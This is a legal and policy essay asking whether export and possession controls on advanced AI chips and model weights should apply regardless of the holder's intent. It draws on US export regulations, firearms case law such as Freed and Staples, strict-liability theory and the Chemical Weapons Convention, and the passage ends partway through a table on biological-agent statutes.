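# Should controls on AI model weights and advanced chips apply regardless of the holder's intent?

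## What it means for a control to bind the item

In the United States, someone who keeps an unregistered hand grenade in their garage has very probably committed a federal crime, whatever their reason for keeping it. Owning a kitchen knife is legal, and the knife generally becomes a matter for the criminal law only when someone stabs a person with it or sets out intending to.

The grenade and the knife can both kill, but the grenade falls under an *item-bound control*, a rule triggered by what the thing is, whatever the holder knows or intends. The knife falls under something closer to a *purpose test*, in which legality depends on what the holder means to do with it. Governments now have to choose between these two kinds of rule, or mix them, for the advanced chips and model weights that artificial intelligence (AI) developers need. The chips do the computing, and the weights are the numbers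 a model learns in training. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports that have both civilian and military uses. Its latest chip rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), responds to the worry that rivals could use American computing power to train models that help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The same chips also choose which products an online shop recommends, a use the rule exempts, so regulators cannot tell from the chip alone which use a buyer has in mind.

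### Scope, fault and purpose

Arguments over whether a control should depend on intent tend to mix up three questions. The first is scope, which is whether the item requires permission. The second is fault, which is what the holder must have known or intended before a court or an agency can penalise them. The third is purpose, which is whether a good reason for having the item excuses someone who lacks permission, or a bad reason condemns someone who is otherwise complying with the control.

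A legislature can answer each of these separately. Suppose a statute requires a licence to keep a certain toxin and punishes anyone who knowingly keeps it without one. Its scope is item-bound because every vial needs a licence, whether a cancer researcher or a poisoner holds it. Its fault requirement is knowledge, so a cleaner who locks up a freezer with a mislabelled vial inside has committed no offence. It has no exception for good purposes, so a researcher who knowingly keeps the toxin without a licence is guilty. If the legislature removed the word "knowingly", the cleaner would be guilty too, though the licence requirement would be unchanged. If it instead kept "knowingly" and added an exception for medical research, the researcher would not be guilty.

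An item-bound control therefore differs from *strict liability*, which means liability without proof that the person knew, intended or was careless about the fact that makes the act unlawful. The two often occur together. In the grenade case, *United States v. Freed* (1971), the Supreme Court did not require proof that the holder knew the grenades were unregistered. In US export law, however, only some penalties for breaking an item-bound control are strict. An unlicensed export of a listed chip breaks the same rule whoever sent it, but prosecutors can win a criminal conviction only if the exporter acted wilfully, while BIS can impose a civil fine without proving knowledge.

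Under a licence requirement, an official also examines the holder's intentions in advance, on an application, whereas a court applying a purpose test examines them after something has gone wrong, or nearly has. BIS has promised to review applications under its new data-centre control case by case, so a harmless project can still get its chips. But a harmless purpose is not a defence for skipping the application.

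### The ladder of fault

When an exporter's chips end up, without a licence, somewhere the law forbids, a statute might require any of five broad levels of blame. Each lower level is easier for the government to prove.

The highest level of fault is acting *wilfully*, which means the exporter knew it was breaking the law. How much of the law it must have known is disputed. *ITAR Criminal Violations*, a note on arms-export prosecutions by the law firm Arent Fox, cites a 2005 trial-court decision, *United States v. Quinn*. The judge agreed with prosecutors that they had to show only that the defendants "knew their precise conduct was unlawful", not that they knew of a licensing requirement. On that view, a man who relabels crates because he believes the shipment is illegal acts wilfully even if he can't name the regulation. The decision is weak authority because it was later vacated on other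 grounds, but the note also cites a 2001 federal appeals court decision that accepted a defendant's "obvious disregard for his known legal duties" as sufficient proof.

One level down, the exporter acted *knowingly*, meaning that it knew the relevant facts, such as where the chips were going, whether or not it knew the law. Much of US export control depends on this word, and BIS gives it a wider meaning than the everyday one. In section 772.1 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it enforces, BIS defines knowledge of a circumstance to include positive knowledge that it exists or "is substantially certain to occur", and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS allows that awareness to be inferred from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or from their "willful avoidance of facts".

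The definition lowers the required degree of certainty from sureness to a high probability, and it stops an exporter from escaping by deliberately not finding out. It still describes the exporter's state of mind, which investigators in practice infer from warning signs that BIS calls red flags. Hughes Hubbard (2025), another law firm, describes eleven new red flags that BIS published for the chip trade in May 2025. One is a customer who refuses to disclose where its parent company is headquartered. Another is a data centre that cannot confirm it has the electricity, cooling or floor space to run what it has ordered. A seller who ships thousands of processors to a building that could not power them will struggle to convince anyone that it suspected nothing.

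*Reason to know* is a lower standard than knowledge. It covers an exporter that did not realise something but should have, given the facts in front of it. The EAR's definition lists "reason to know" as a variant of "knowledge", then explains both in terms of awareness. The Treasury Department's *§ 850.216* (2024), by contrast, lists actual knowledge, awareness of a high probability, and reason to know as three alternatives, any one of which is enough. That definition applies to a separate set of rules on American investment in foreign technology companies. On the natural reading, Treasury can reach an investor who suspected nothing but should have, while BIS cannot reach an exporter in the same position.

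BIS tried to close the gap in 2004 by proposing to add a "reasonable person" standard to its definition and replace the phrase "high probability", but the text in force in August 2026 still had the old wording. Enforcement may have moved toward that standard anyway. *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025), a post on New York University's compliance-law blog, describes a 2025 settlement based on what an exporter had reason to know, and calls this an escalation in the agency's use of a long-standing definition. (The high-probability test has been in the EAR since 1996 and, as the post also notes, in the US statute against foreign bribery since 1988, where it covers companies that pay middlemen and ask no questions.) However, a settlement is an agreement between an agency and a company, and no court has to accept the legal theory behind it.

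The next level is liability for *carelessness with a due-diligence defence*. The government must prove that the unlicensed shipment took place, and the exporter escapes liability if it can prove that it took reasonable care. This differs from the level above mainly in who carries the burden of proof. If two companies make identical checks on a customer but only one keeps the paperwork, only that company escapes liability.

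The lowest standard is strict liability, under which exporting the chips without a licence is enough to establish a violation. Care and good faith may reduce the penalty, but they do not remove the violation.

### Knowledge of what?

A statute that requires knowledge must also settle what the person has to know. A van driver might not know that there is a box in the back. He might know about the box but think it holds plumbing parts. Or he might know that it holds grenades but wrongly believe they are registered. The first mistake is about having the item, the second is about what it is, and the third is about its legal status. A court can excuse the second without excusing the third, and *Freed* concerned only the third.

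The distinction matters more for AI than for grenades because people can recognize a grenade by sight. A technician can see a server in a rack without knowing which processors are inside it. He can read the model number off a processor without knowing that its performance puts it on a control list. With weights, people can easily make even the most basic mistake of not knowing that they have them. Backup software copies files overnight to machines whose owners never asked for those particular files, and a file's name may not indicate its contents. A rule that required none of the three kinds of knowledge would be harsh on chip dealers, and it would make the liability of people who run ordinary storage systems depend largely on chance.

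### Three ways a licence requirement arises

Under BIS's *Part 736*, which sets out the EAR's ten general prohibitions, a person can export from the United States without a licence unless the regulations affirmatively require one. Whether they do depends on how the item is classified, where it is going, who will use it, what they will use it for, and what else the exporter does to support the project. A licence requirement can arise from these facts in three main ways.

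The most familiar control of this kind is a listing. An exporter finds the item's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), the code of its entry on the control list; for advanced AI chips the main one is 3A090. The exporter then checks the destination against a country chart. If BIS's reason for controlling the item applies to that country, the export needs a licence or a specific exception. General Prohibition One, which contains this rule, doesn't mention what the exporter knows or what the buyer wants. This is the part of the system that binds the item, though the destination also matters, since the same chip may need a licence for one country but not for another. In November 2026 BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations that need a licence, citing a higher than normal risk that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. Companies with American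 headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

A licence requirement can also arise from what the exporter knows about the use or the user. General Prohibition Five forbids anyone to "knowingly" send any item subject to the EAR, including goods on no list, to a forbidden end use or end user without a licence. The November 2026 rule adds a control of this type for listed chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it applies when the exporter has knowledge that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

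Under these end-use controls, the licence requirement arises only if the exporter knows of the forbidden use, whereas the toxin statute set a rule for everybody and used knowledge to decide who was to blame for breaking it. An exporter who really has no idea that a data centre serves Chinese clients therefore doesn't need this particular licence. That gives every seller a motive to learn as little as possible, and BIS has built the new rule to counter it. Exporters have to keep records of the checks that a data centre makes on its own customers. If the data centre won't supply enough information, National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reads the rule as raising a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) goes further, saying that the supplier is then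 presumed to know of a forbidden use. If Katten is right, a seller that ships to a data centre which keeps silent about its customers is in much the same position as a seller that knew of the forbidden use, and the control applies almost as if it didn't depend on knowledge.

Some requirements fit neither description neatly. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates a rule, introduced in November 2023, that advanced chips need a licence when the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country, even if the buyer itself is somewhere else. The rule depends on the buyer's identity, so a Chinese retailer's subsidiary in Europe needs a licence for its chips even if nobody suggests that it plans to do harm.

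Finally, BIS can tell a company that it needs a licence by sending what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, or more plainly a *notice letter*. Several sections in the part of the EAR on end uses give BIS this power. If a company receives the notice while its shipment is in transit, it may not proceed any further until it has the licence. The new data-centre control includes the same power for items that BIS believes present an unacceptable risk of being put to the forbidden use. A notice letter is quick because BIS need not first amend the control list, and it removes any dispute about what the company knew, but it binds only those who receive it.

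### Chips and weights as things to control

An advanced AI chip is a processor built to perform the enormous number of simple calculations needed to train and run an AI model. Factories form its circuits in and on a piece of semiconductor, and only a handful of factories in the world, most of them owned by the Taiwanese company TSMC, can make the best chips. Chips can be counted, and a chip that goes to one buyer is no longer available to another. Regulators also measure computing power, using total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The threshold in the November 2026 rule is 12 million TPP, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or some 16,000 TPP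 apiece. But a chip's location does not reveal who is using it, because a customer in one country can rent the power of chips in another. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity this way fell outside the EAR, because the provider was not sending the user any goods, software or technology.

Model weights are the numbers produced by training, and together with the software to run them they make up a working model. At two bytes per number, a model with 70 billion weights is a 140-gigabyte file, which fits on a portable drive. Such a file counts as an item under export law because the EAR's definition covers software and technology as well as goods. BIS gave certain weights their own ECCN, 4E091, in January 2025 and removed it in the November 2026 rule. Weights are hard to control physically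 because copying the file takes little effort and leaves the original in place. An owner may therefore not notice that weights have been stolen, and nobody can tell how many copies exist. If a developer releases weights for anyone to download, no later rule can recover every copy. A copy still needs chips to run on, and the largest models need many.

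## Hand grenades and machine guns: crimes of possession

Possession offences are about as close as criminal law comes to a purely item-bound control, because prosecutors need not prove that the accused did anything with the object or planned to. Prosecutors usually must prove that the accused knew something about the object, but American and English judges disagree about how much the accused must have known.

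The grenade case, *United States v. Freed*, arose under the National Firearms Act of 1934, which forbids anyone to "receive or possess a firearm which is not registered to him". The Act defines "firearm" to include grenades, machine guns and sawed-off shotguns, but not ordinary hunting rifles. As the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Freed*, only lawful makers and importers can register such a weapon. To transfer one, the owner must apply to have it registered to the new holder and submit the new holder's fingerprints and photograph, along with a law enforcement official's certificate that the weapon is intended for lawful uses. The new holder may not take the weapon until the government approves. Someone who already has an unregistered grenade cannot make it legal by registering it late.

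An official considers the holder's purpose once, before the transfer, and a good purpose doesn't help anyone who skipped that step. In a 1977 case, *United States v. Homa*, a man with white phosphorus grenades testified that he had peaceful uses for them, and training manuals in evidence suggested that even soldiers use them mainly for signalling and smoke screens. The court saw a problem with considering purpose at all, because if an evil purpose could bring an otherwise exempt device under the Act, an innocent purpose should presumably exempt a grenade. It concluded that the Act regulates the device, whatever the holder's purpose.

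### Knowing it is a grenade

In *Freed*, prosecutors charged the defendants with possessing unregistered hand grenades and conspiring to possess them. The judge dismissed the charges before trial, partly because the indictment did not allege a guilty state of mind. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice Douglas wrote that the Act required no "specific intent or knowledge that the hand grenades were unregistered".

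Douglas had to deal with an earlier case, *Lambert v. California* (1957), in which the Court had sided with a woman convicted under a Los Angeles ordinance. The ordinance made it a crime for anyone with a felony conviction to stay in the city for more than five days without registering. Being in Los Angeles gives nobody a reason to ask whether they need to register, and the Court held that the city could not convict a person who did not know of the duty and probably had no way of knowing. Douglas thought grenades were different because nobody would be surprised to learn that having them is "not an innocent act". He also relied on *United States v. Balint*, a 1922 decision about narcotics. In that case, Chief Justice Taft reasoned that Congress had weighed the injustice of punishing an innocent seller against the danger to innocent buyers, and had chosen to risk the injustice.

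*Freed* made liability strict only for the grenades' missing registration, although lawyers often cite it as an example of strict liability. Justice Brennan, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, showed this by dividing the offence into three facts that prosecutors must establish: that the accused possessed certain items, that the items were grenades, and that the grenades were unregistered. He noted that the government and the Court agreed that the accused must know the first two. Someone who kept a live grenade on a desk, believing it was a novelty cigarette lighter, would therefore have to be acquitted.

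### Things that warn their holder

Later in 1971, in *United States v. International Minerals & Chemical Corp.*, the Court explained more fully why ignorance about registration should not matter. The company had shipped sulfuric and hydrofluosilicic acids without writing "Corrosive Liquid" on the shipping papers, as a federal regulation required. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly violates any such regulation". The company argued, reasonably given the wording, that you cannot knowingly violate a regulation you have never heard of.

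Douglas, writing for six justices, read "knowingly" as requiring knowledge of the facts, not of the law. A shipper who honestly thought the drums held distilled water would be innocent. But a shipper who knew they held acid could be guilty without knowing about the labelling rule, because with dangerous materials "the probability of regulation is so great" that the law presumes anyone handling them knows about it. Douglas accepted that this reasoning has limits. Congress may also regulate pencils, dental floss and paper clips, he wrote, but convicting people who didn't know they were breaking a rule about paper clips might violate the constitutional guarantee of due process.

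The presumption depends on the kind of item. Someone who knows they have drums of acid has a reason to find out the rules, because acid burns, but someone with a paper clip has no such reason, however many regulations apply to it.

Justice Stewart dissented, joined by Harlan and Brennan. He pointed out that Congress had considered weakening the word "knowingly" in this statute in 1960 and had decided to keep it. He also argued that the decision would affect only casual shippers, since trucking companies already had to know the regulations and jurors would readily infer that regular shippers knew them too. A casual shipper might send one package of acid in a lifetime, assume that the carrier would see to the labels, and face up to a year in prison. This pattern, in which strictness mainly affects amateurs, recurs in nearly every argument for removing a knowledge requirement.

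### The rifle that was a machine gun

Lower courts extended the grenade reasoning to guns. In *United States v. Cowper* (1974), for instance, a federal appeals court put an automatic rifle in the same class of highly dangerous materials. The Supreme Court first took up the question in *Staples v. United States* (1994).

Police and federal agents searching Harold Staples's home had found an AR-15, the civilian version of the military M-16. An unmodified AR-15 fires one shot for each pull of the trigger. Its makers fit a metal stop that keeps an M-16 selector switch, if someone installs one, from turning to automatic fire. On Staples's rifle, somebody had filed away the stop and installed the switch, an M-16 hammer and other military parts. When the agents tested the rifle, it fired more than one shot per pull, which made it a machine gun under the Act, and it was unregistered. Staples testified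 that it had never fired automatically while he had it, and that it barely worked as a semi-automatic.

Staples asked the judge to tell the jury that he was guilty only if he knew the gun would fire automatically. The judge instead told them it was enough if Staples knew he had a dangerous device of a type "as would alert one to the likelihood of regulation". The jury convicted him, and he received five years' probation and a $5,000 fine, though the maximum sentence was ten years in prison.

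The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by seven to two. Justice Thomas, writing for five of the seven, began from the common-law presumption that a crime requires knowledge of the facts that make the conduct illegal. The Act didn't mention knowledge, but Thomas would not infer from this that Congress meant to dispense with the requirement. The government replied that guns, like grenades, are dangerous enough to put their owners on notice. Thomas answered that danger isn't sufficient. About half of American homes contained a gun, and in most states buying a rifle would no more alert a person to regulation than buying a car would. On the government's reading, someone could inherit a gun, leave it untouched in the attic and face ten years in prison if it turned out to be automatic, and some semi-automatics turn into machine guns through wear. Thomas also doubted that heavy regulation creates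 notice by itself. Food stamps were closely regulated too, and in 1985 the Court had still required proof that a man accused of misusing them knew his conduct was unauthorised.

The penalty was a further reason. Early offences without a knowledge requirement mostly carried fines or short jail terms, and Thomas thought an offence carrying ten years in prison was hard to treat as a minor regulatory breach. He called the holding narrow and based it on the nature of the device, what people could legitimately expect when dealing with it, and the penalty. He left Congress free to write a stricter rule explicitly.

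Justice Ginsburg reached the same result by asking how much a defendant must know. A defendant might know only that they have an object, that the object is a dangerous weapon, or, more specifically, that it is a machine gun. The government argued that the second level was enough, and assured the Court that nobody would go to prison for a machine gun they took for a toy or a violin case. Ginsburg thought this standard still exposed too many ordinary gun owners to conviction. Under this case and *Freed*, the holder must know the features that bring the object under the Act, but need not know that it is unregistered.

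Justice Stevens, in dissent, thought the majority had drawn the line in the wrong place. The Act dated from the era of Al Capone, twelve years after the Court had read the narcotics law strictly in *Balint*, and its drafters had deliberately copied that law's wording so that courts would read the Act the same way. Courts had done so for about half a century. The gun was also easier to convert into a machine gun than an ordinary household gun, and more than a fifth of the machine guns that federal agents seized or bought in one eighteen-month period had been converted from semi-automatics. Stevens pointed out that, on the majority's reading, the owner of a sawed-off shotgun who knows that its barrel measures 17.5 inches is guilty, but an owner who believes that the same barrel measures 18 inches is not. He also argued that the majority had no principled reason to forgive a mistake about the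 kind of gun while punishing a mistake about whether it was registered, because both owners are equally innocent.

He is right that the two owners are equally innocent. The better defence of the line is that they had unequal opportunities to discover their mistake. A person who knows they have a machine gun has every reason to look into the law, whereas a person who thinks they have a common rifle has little reason to take it apart. But this defence also depends on the facts of each case. A knowledgeable owner might have learned a good deal from a filed-down metal stop and a military selector switch, and Thomas expressly left open what a jury could infer about Staples himself.

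### The English torch

English courts have gone much further. Section 5 of the Firearms Act 1968 makes it an offence to possess certain prohibited weapons without authority. In *R v Deyemi and Edwards* (2007), two men had a stun weapon that they said they had mistaken for a torch. The mistake is easy to make, as the stun gun in another Court of Appeal case, *Regina v Noel Weaver*, also resembled a torch apart from its exposed electrodes. The Court of Appeal upheld the strict reading of section 5 in *Deyemi*, holding that Parliament had intended a "draconian prohibition". According to the summary by LCCSA (2007), an association of London criminal defence solicitors, prosecutors had to prove only that the accused possessed the object and that it was a prohibited weapon, not that he knew, or even could have known, what it was.

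Under the American rule, a man who mistook his weapon for a torch would be acquitted unless prosecutors proved that he knew it was a weapon. English courts would convict him even if he could not have discovered his mistake by taking more care.

The Court of Appeal set out the reasons in *R v Bradish* (1990), a case about a canister of CS gas, and repeated them in *Nasir Zahid v R* (2010). The possession sections don't mention knowledge, although other parts of the firearms legislation do. For a convertible imitation firearm, for example, a 1982 Act gives the accused a defence if they show that they did not know, and had no reason to suspect, that it could readily be converted. The judges inferred that Parliament had chosen not to include such a defence in the possession sections. They also worried that defendants would lie. Someone carrying a gun part could easily claim not to have recognised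 it, and a "London lout" could say he thought the ammonia in an unmarked bottle was something to drink. The court thought the scope for evasion would be too great even if the accused had to prove their ignorance.

*Zahid* offers some evidence on that point. Police arrested Nasir Zahid over an unpaid traffic fine and found two expanding bullets in his jacket, then 38 more in a washbag at his house. He said that he had found a package on his doorstep and taken it for bolts or screws left by workmen. The judge ruled that this was no defence, so Zahid pleaded guilty. But the judge still had to decide what Zahid had known in order to sentence him. He held a hearing, found the same story "utterly improbable" and imposed thirty months in prison. The strict rule therefore only moved the inquiry into Zahid's mind to after the conviction, where a judge carried it out instead of a jury. The judge also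 had no apparent difficulty in rejecting the kind of excuse that *Bradish* had called hard to disprove. This one case doesn't show that courts would catch more plausible lies, but it suggests that the risk of evasion depends a lot on the circumstances.

English law still requires possession, which leaves some room for choice. In a 1968 drugs case, *Warner v Metropolitan Police Commissioner*, Lord Pearce said that a person does not possess something slipped into their bag without their knowledge. He would also have excused someone who was completely mistaken about what was in a package, had no suspicions, and had no reasonable chance to open it. The Court of Appeal has refused to extend this second excuse to firearms. Possession can also be brief. In *Jenkins v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2020), a man continued a car journey with someone else's stun gun on board. The judges said that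 the short time was no defence, and that he could have got out or insisted that the owner leave with the stun gun.

Heavy penalties have not made the English approach more lenient, as they did the American one. LCCSA (2013) summarises a case about imported Tasers and stun guns disguised as mobile phones or knuckledusters. The Court of Appeal described the five-year minimum sentence for certain firearms offences as intentionally draconian and refused to treat the case as exceptional, even though the weapons weren't lethal and the offender was 61, of good character and suffering from depression.

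### Punishing people who could not have known

The usual philosophical objection to strict liability comes from H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher. In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), he argued that the state should punish only people who had the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey the law. Part of his reason was that this gives people control over their own lives, since they can avoid punishment by choosing differently or taking more care. A man who believes he is holding a torch has no such control. The criminal lawyer Andrew Ashworth has argued more specifically that offences punishable by prison should not impose strict liability. Justice Stewart made a similar objection when he called the conviction of casual acid shippers "a perversion of the purpose of criminal law".

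The best reply is that Hart's principle is right, but the fair opportunity came earlier. Nobody has to sell narcotics or ship acid. A company that does so knows the business is dangerous, profits from it, can hire a lawyer, and often needs a licence that sets out its duties. Even if it later makes an honest mistake about one drum, it could have stayed out of the business or run it more carefully. Licensing greatly strengthens this argument because it marks the moment of entry and gives the state a chance to explain the rules.

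The reply is persuasive for professionals, though it supports a fine more readily than a prison sentence. It doesn't justify convicting someone who never knowingly entered the activity. By their own account, the men in *Deyemi* had not taken up the stun-gun trade, and the heir with a rifle in the attic hasn't entered any trade. Convicting them requires Taft's argument that the public's safety is worth some unjust convictions. The strength of that argument depends on how many guilty people would otherwise escape and how much harm they would do. The English and American judges had no figures for either. Thomas expected few to escape, since prosecutors can prove knowledge from circumstances, and an owner who fires an automatic weapon even once learns what it is.

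Canada has tried to keep most of the deterrence while sparing the blameless. In *R v Sault Ste. Marie* (1978), an Ontario city had hired a contractor to dispose of its rubbish, and pollution from the site reached nearby water. The city faced a charge of discharging the pollution or permitting it. Justice Dickson, writing for the Supreme Court of Canada, held that most regulatory offences belong in a middle category. Prosecutors prove that the forbidden act happened, and the accused then has a due-diligence defence, which also covers people who reasonably believed in facts that would have made the act innocent. (Canadian lawyers call this category "strict liability", and use "absolute liability" for what strict liability means here.)

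If English firearms law had such a defence, a man whose device looked convincingly like a torch could show it to the court to prove that anyone would have been fooled. Lying would also be much less of a concern, because the accused would have to prove his story, and an implausible one would fail. However, some innocent people would be unable to prove that they had been careful. That is easier to accept when the accused is a city with a legal department than when it is a person facing prison, and Dickson confined his middle category to regulatory offences. For crimes in the full sense, Canadian law still presumes that prosecutors must prove a guilty mind.

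### A server and a file

The following application of *Staples* to AI hardware and weights is the author's own, not a court's. Suppose Congress made it a crime, punishable by ten years in prison, to possess an unregistered server whose chips exceed some performance threshold, or an unregistered copy of certain model weights, and the statute did not mention knowledge. A court following Thomas would look at the nature of the item, what its holders can legitimately expect, and the penalty.

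The holder of a server full of AI chips can tell that it is expensive and needs far more power and cooling than ordinary office equipment. These features show that it is valuable, but not that it is dangerous like acid or a grenade. Companies buy such machines openly to run recommendation systems and customer-service software, so the tradition of lawful ownership that protected Staples would protect them too. The feature that triggers the law would also be hidden from view, as the filed-down stop was on his rifle. The server therefore resembles the rifle on the first two factors, and the long prison sentence is another reason to treat them alike. The court would probably require proof that the holder knew which chips the machine contained, or at least knew the performance that brought it under the statute.

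That would be easy to prove for most commercial owners, because the processors' model number is on the invoice and the buyer paid for their performance. The requirement would protect people who acquired the machine by accident, such as a liquidator clearing out a bankrupt firm or a school that accepted donated equipment. They resemble Stewart's casual shipper.

A law that applied only to large clusters could be strict about registration with much less unfairness than one that applied to single machines. The threshold in BIS's November 2026 rule is roughly equivalent to 750 H100s, which would fill about 94 servers at the usual eight chips each. Nobody owns that many servers by mistake, and anyone running a cluster of that size has entered an industry and can be expected to ask about its rules.

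Weights give far less warning than grenades do that possessing them may be a crime. Some holders would not know they had the file, a problem that also arises under the British offence of possessing certain image generators. Even a person who deliberately downloaded a model might be unable to tell whether the law covered it. If the statute defined controlled weights by the amount of computing used to train them, the holder could not find that number by inspecting the file or running the model, whereas Staples could have learned what his rifle was by firing it. People have also been downloading published weights lawfully for years, so having some on a laptop is closer to owning a common rifle than to owning a grenade.

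Some model weights may be more dangerous than any grenade because they could help someone build a biological weapon, but Thomas rejected the argument that danger alone puts a holder on notice. Grenade holders are on notice because people can recognise grenades and almost nobody has one innocently. Neither is generally true of a file of weights, and it would be unfair to convict an administrator whose backup system made a second copy of a model overnight. An employee who copies an unreleased model out of a laboratory's protected system is in roughly the same position as someone who knows they have a grenade, since the access controls, the confidentiality agreement and the secrecy around the model all make it clear that this is no ordinary file. It would be fair to convict that employee without proving that they also knew about the register.

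## Chemical weapons and smallpox virus: purpose tests and flat bans

Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. A treaty that banned chlorine would have been unworkable, but one that banned only purpose-made poisons would have let armies keep using chlorine as a weapon.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and is overseen by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), makes purpose part of the definition of a weapon. Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Such a chemical is a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception applies only as long as the type and quantity fit those purposes. The permitted purposes include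 industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that don't depend on poisoning anyone, such as rocket fuel.

The condition about type and quantity matters because inspectors can't observe a government's intentions, but they can see that a factory is making far more of a chemical than the country's hospitals and farms could use. A holder has to satisfy both parts of the test. A pharmacist who plans to poison a neighbour fails because of that intention, even if the dose is small, and a ministry that sincerely wants to do research fails if it stockpiles hundreds of tonnes.

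Article II relies only in part on purpose. It also classifies munitions and devices as chemical weapons if they are "specifically designed" to cause harm by releasing toxic chemicals. A nerve-gas shell is therefore a chemical weapon because of its design, whatever its owner plans to do with it.

### The schedules

Besides the purpose test, the Convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors may visit. Guidance from the UK government (2016) describes Schedule 1 as chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons and that have little or no permitted use. Schedule 2 chemicals have limited commercial uses. Companies can handle more of a chemical before they are open to inspection if it has more ordinary uses. Any declared Schedule 1 production facility can be inspected, but a Schedule 2 site can be inspected only above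 a threshold, which is 10 kilograms a year for some chemicals and a tonne for others.

The Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets a country hold Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, a shorter list than the one in Article II. The country may have no more than one tonne of them in total at any time, and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year. It must generally make them at a single small-scale facility, where the size of the reaction vessels is also capped. One other facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective work, such as testing gas masks, and other approved facilities may each make up to 10 kilograms a year for research or medicine. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine need not declare it under these rules.

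A good purpose is therefore necessary but not sufficient. A country with a genuine medical need for two tonnes of a Schedule 1 chemical could not lawfully have them. With fixed limits, inspectors don't have to argue about whether a need is genuine, but the occasional honest case is refused. States have adjusted the rules where they seemed unreasonably strict. Transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals between countries normally require 30 days' notice, but for 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, sent for medical or diagnostic use, notice at the time of transfer is enough.

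Lists also lag behind events. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent from the Novichok family, which was not on any schedule. It was still a chemical weapon, because Article II covers every toxic chemical intended for a forbidden purpose, but nobody had to declare a facility that made it. Member states then added the family to Schedule 1. The change came into force in June 2020, more than two years after the attack, and OPCW (2020) guidance explained that the existing declaration rules would apply to the new entries from that date.

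### The goldfish problem

The Convention binds governments, which must pass their own laws to bind individuals. Congress did so in 1998, closely copying the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon and making it a federal crime to knowingly possess or use one. The sentence can be any term of years or, if a victim dies, life imprisonment or death.

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned in 2006 that her closest friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. As the Supreme Court recounted in *Bond v. United States* (2014), she took an arsenic compound from her employer and bought another toxic chemical on Amazon. She went to the friend's house at least 24 times to spread them on the car door, mailbox and doorknob, hoping to cause a rash. The friend could easily see the chemicals, and her only injury was a minor burn on her thumb. Postal inspectors caught Bond on camera. Federal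 prosecutors charged her with stealing mail and with possessing and using a chemical weapon, and the trial judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

The prosecutors had a strong case on the wording of the statute, because the chemicals could do permanent harm and revenge isn't a peaceful purpose. But the same reasoning covers almost every product kept under a kitchen sink. Chief Justice Roberts gave the example of a parent who, tired of nagging the children to clean the goldfish tank, considers poisoning the fish with a few drops of vinegar. Fish are animals, and killing them out of exasperation is hardly a peaceful purpose, so the vinegar would become a chemical weapon when the parent formed the plan.

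All nine justices agreed that Bond's conviction could not stand, though only six accepted Roberts's reasons. He relied on a presumption that Congress leaves local crime to the states unless it clearly indicates otherwise, and he found no clear indication here. He also said that the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" depends on both the chemicals and the circumstances of their use. Bond's chemicals might qualify if someone used them to poison a city's water supply, but not when Bond, a jealous wife, smeared them on a doorknob. The Court did not limit the government's power to prosecute terrorism and acts that could cause mass suffering. Earlier defendants under the statute included a man with enough potassium cyanide to kill 450 people and another who had tried to get nerve gas for an attack on a courthouse.

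Justice Scalia, concurring in the result in *Bond*, thought the statute plainly covered what Bond did but that Congress had no constitutional power to prohibit it. He objected that the majority had replaced a broad law with one that was "broad and unintelligible". He asked whether, if household detergent is now exempt, the statute would still cover someone who used it to poison a neighbourhood water fountain. People need to know in advance whether they are committing a felony, and a test that depends on all the circumstances makes that hard.

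Scalia has the better reading of the text. The trouble arose because Congress used a definition written for governments to define a crime for individuals. A very wide definition does little harm between governments, because no country will accuse another over a trivial poisoning, but in criminal law it lets federal prosecutors choose to bring a chemical weapons charge in nearly every poisoning. Congress could have added a threshold of harm or reserved the most severe penalties for Schedule 1 chemicals, and Bond's case would then have gone to a Pennsylvania court as an assault.

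A careless AI statute could repeat the mistake. Suppose a legislature defined a dangerous model as any model that can help someone cause serious harm, unless it is intended for peaceful purposes. Nearly every capable chatbot would meet the first half of the definition. A man who used one to draft threatening letters to his former wife would arguably possess a dangerous model, and could face a penalty meant for bioterrorists.

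### Three American rules on biological agents

Congress has treated biological agents differently, combining a purpose test with controls on particular items. The main provisions are in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, and every possession offence below requires that the holder acted knowingly.

| Provision | What it covers | What makes possession a crime | Does a peaceful purpose excuse it? | Prison term |
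|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 175(b) | Any biological agent or toxin | A type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies | Yes | Up to 10 years |
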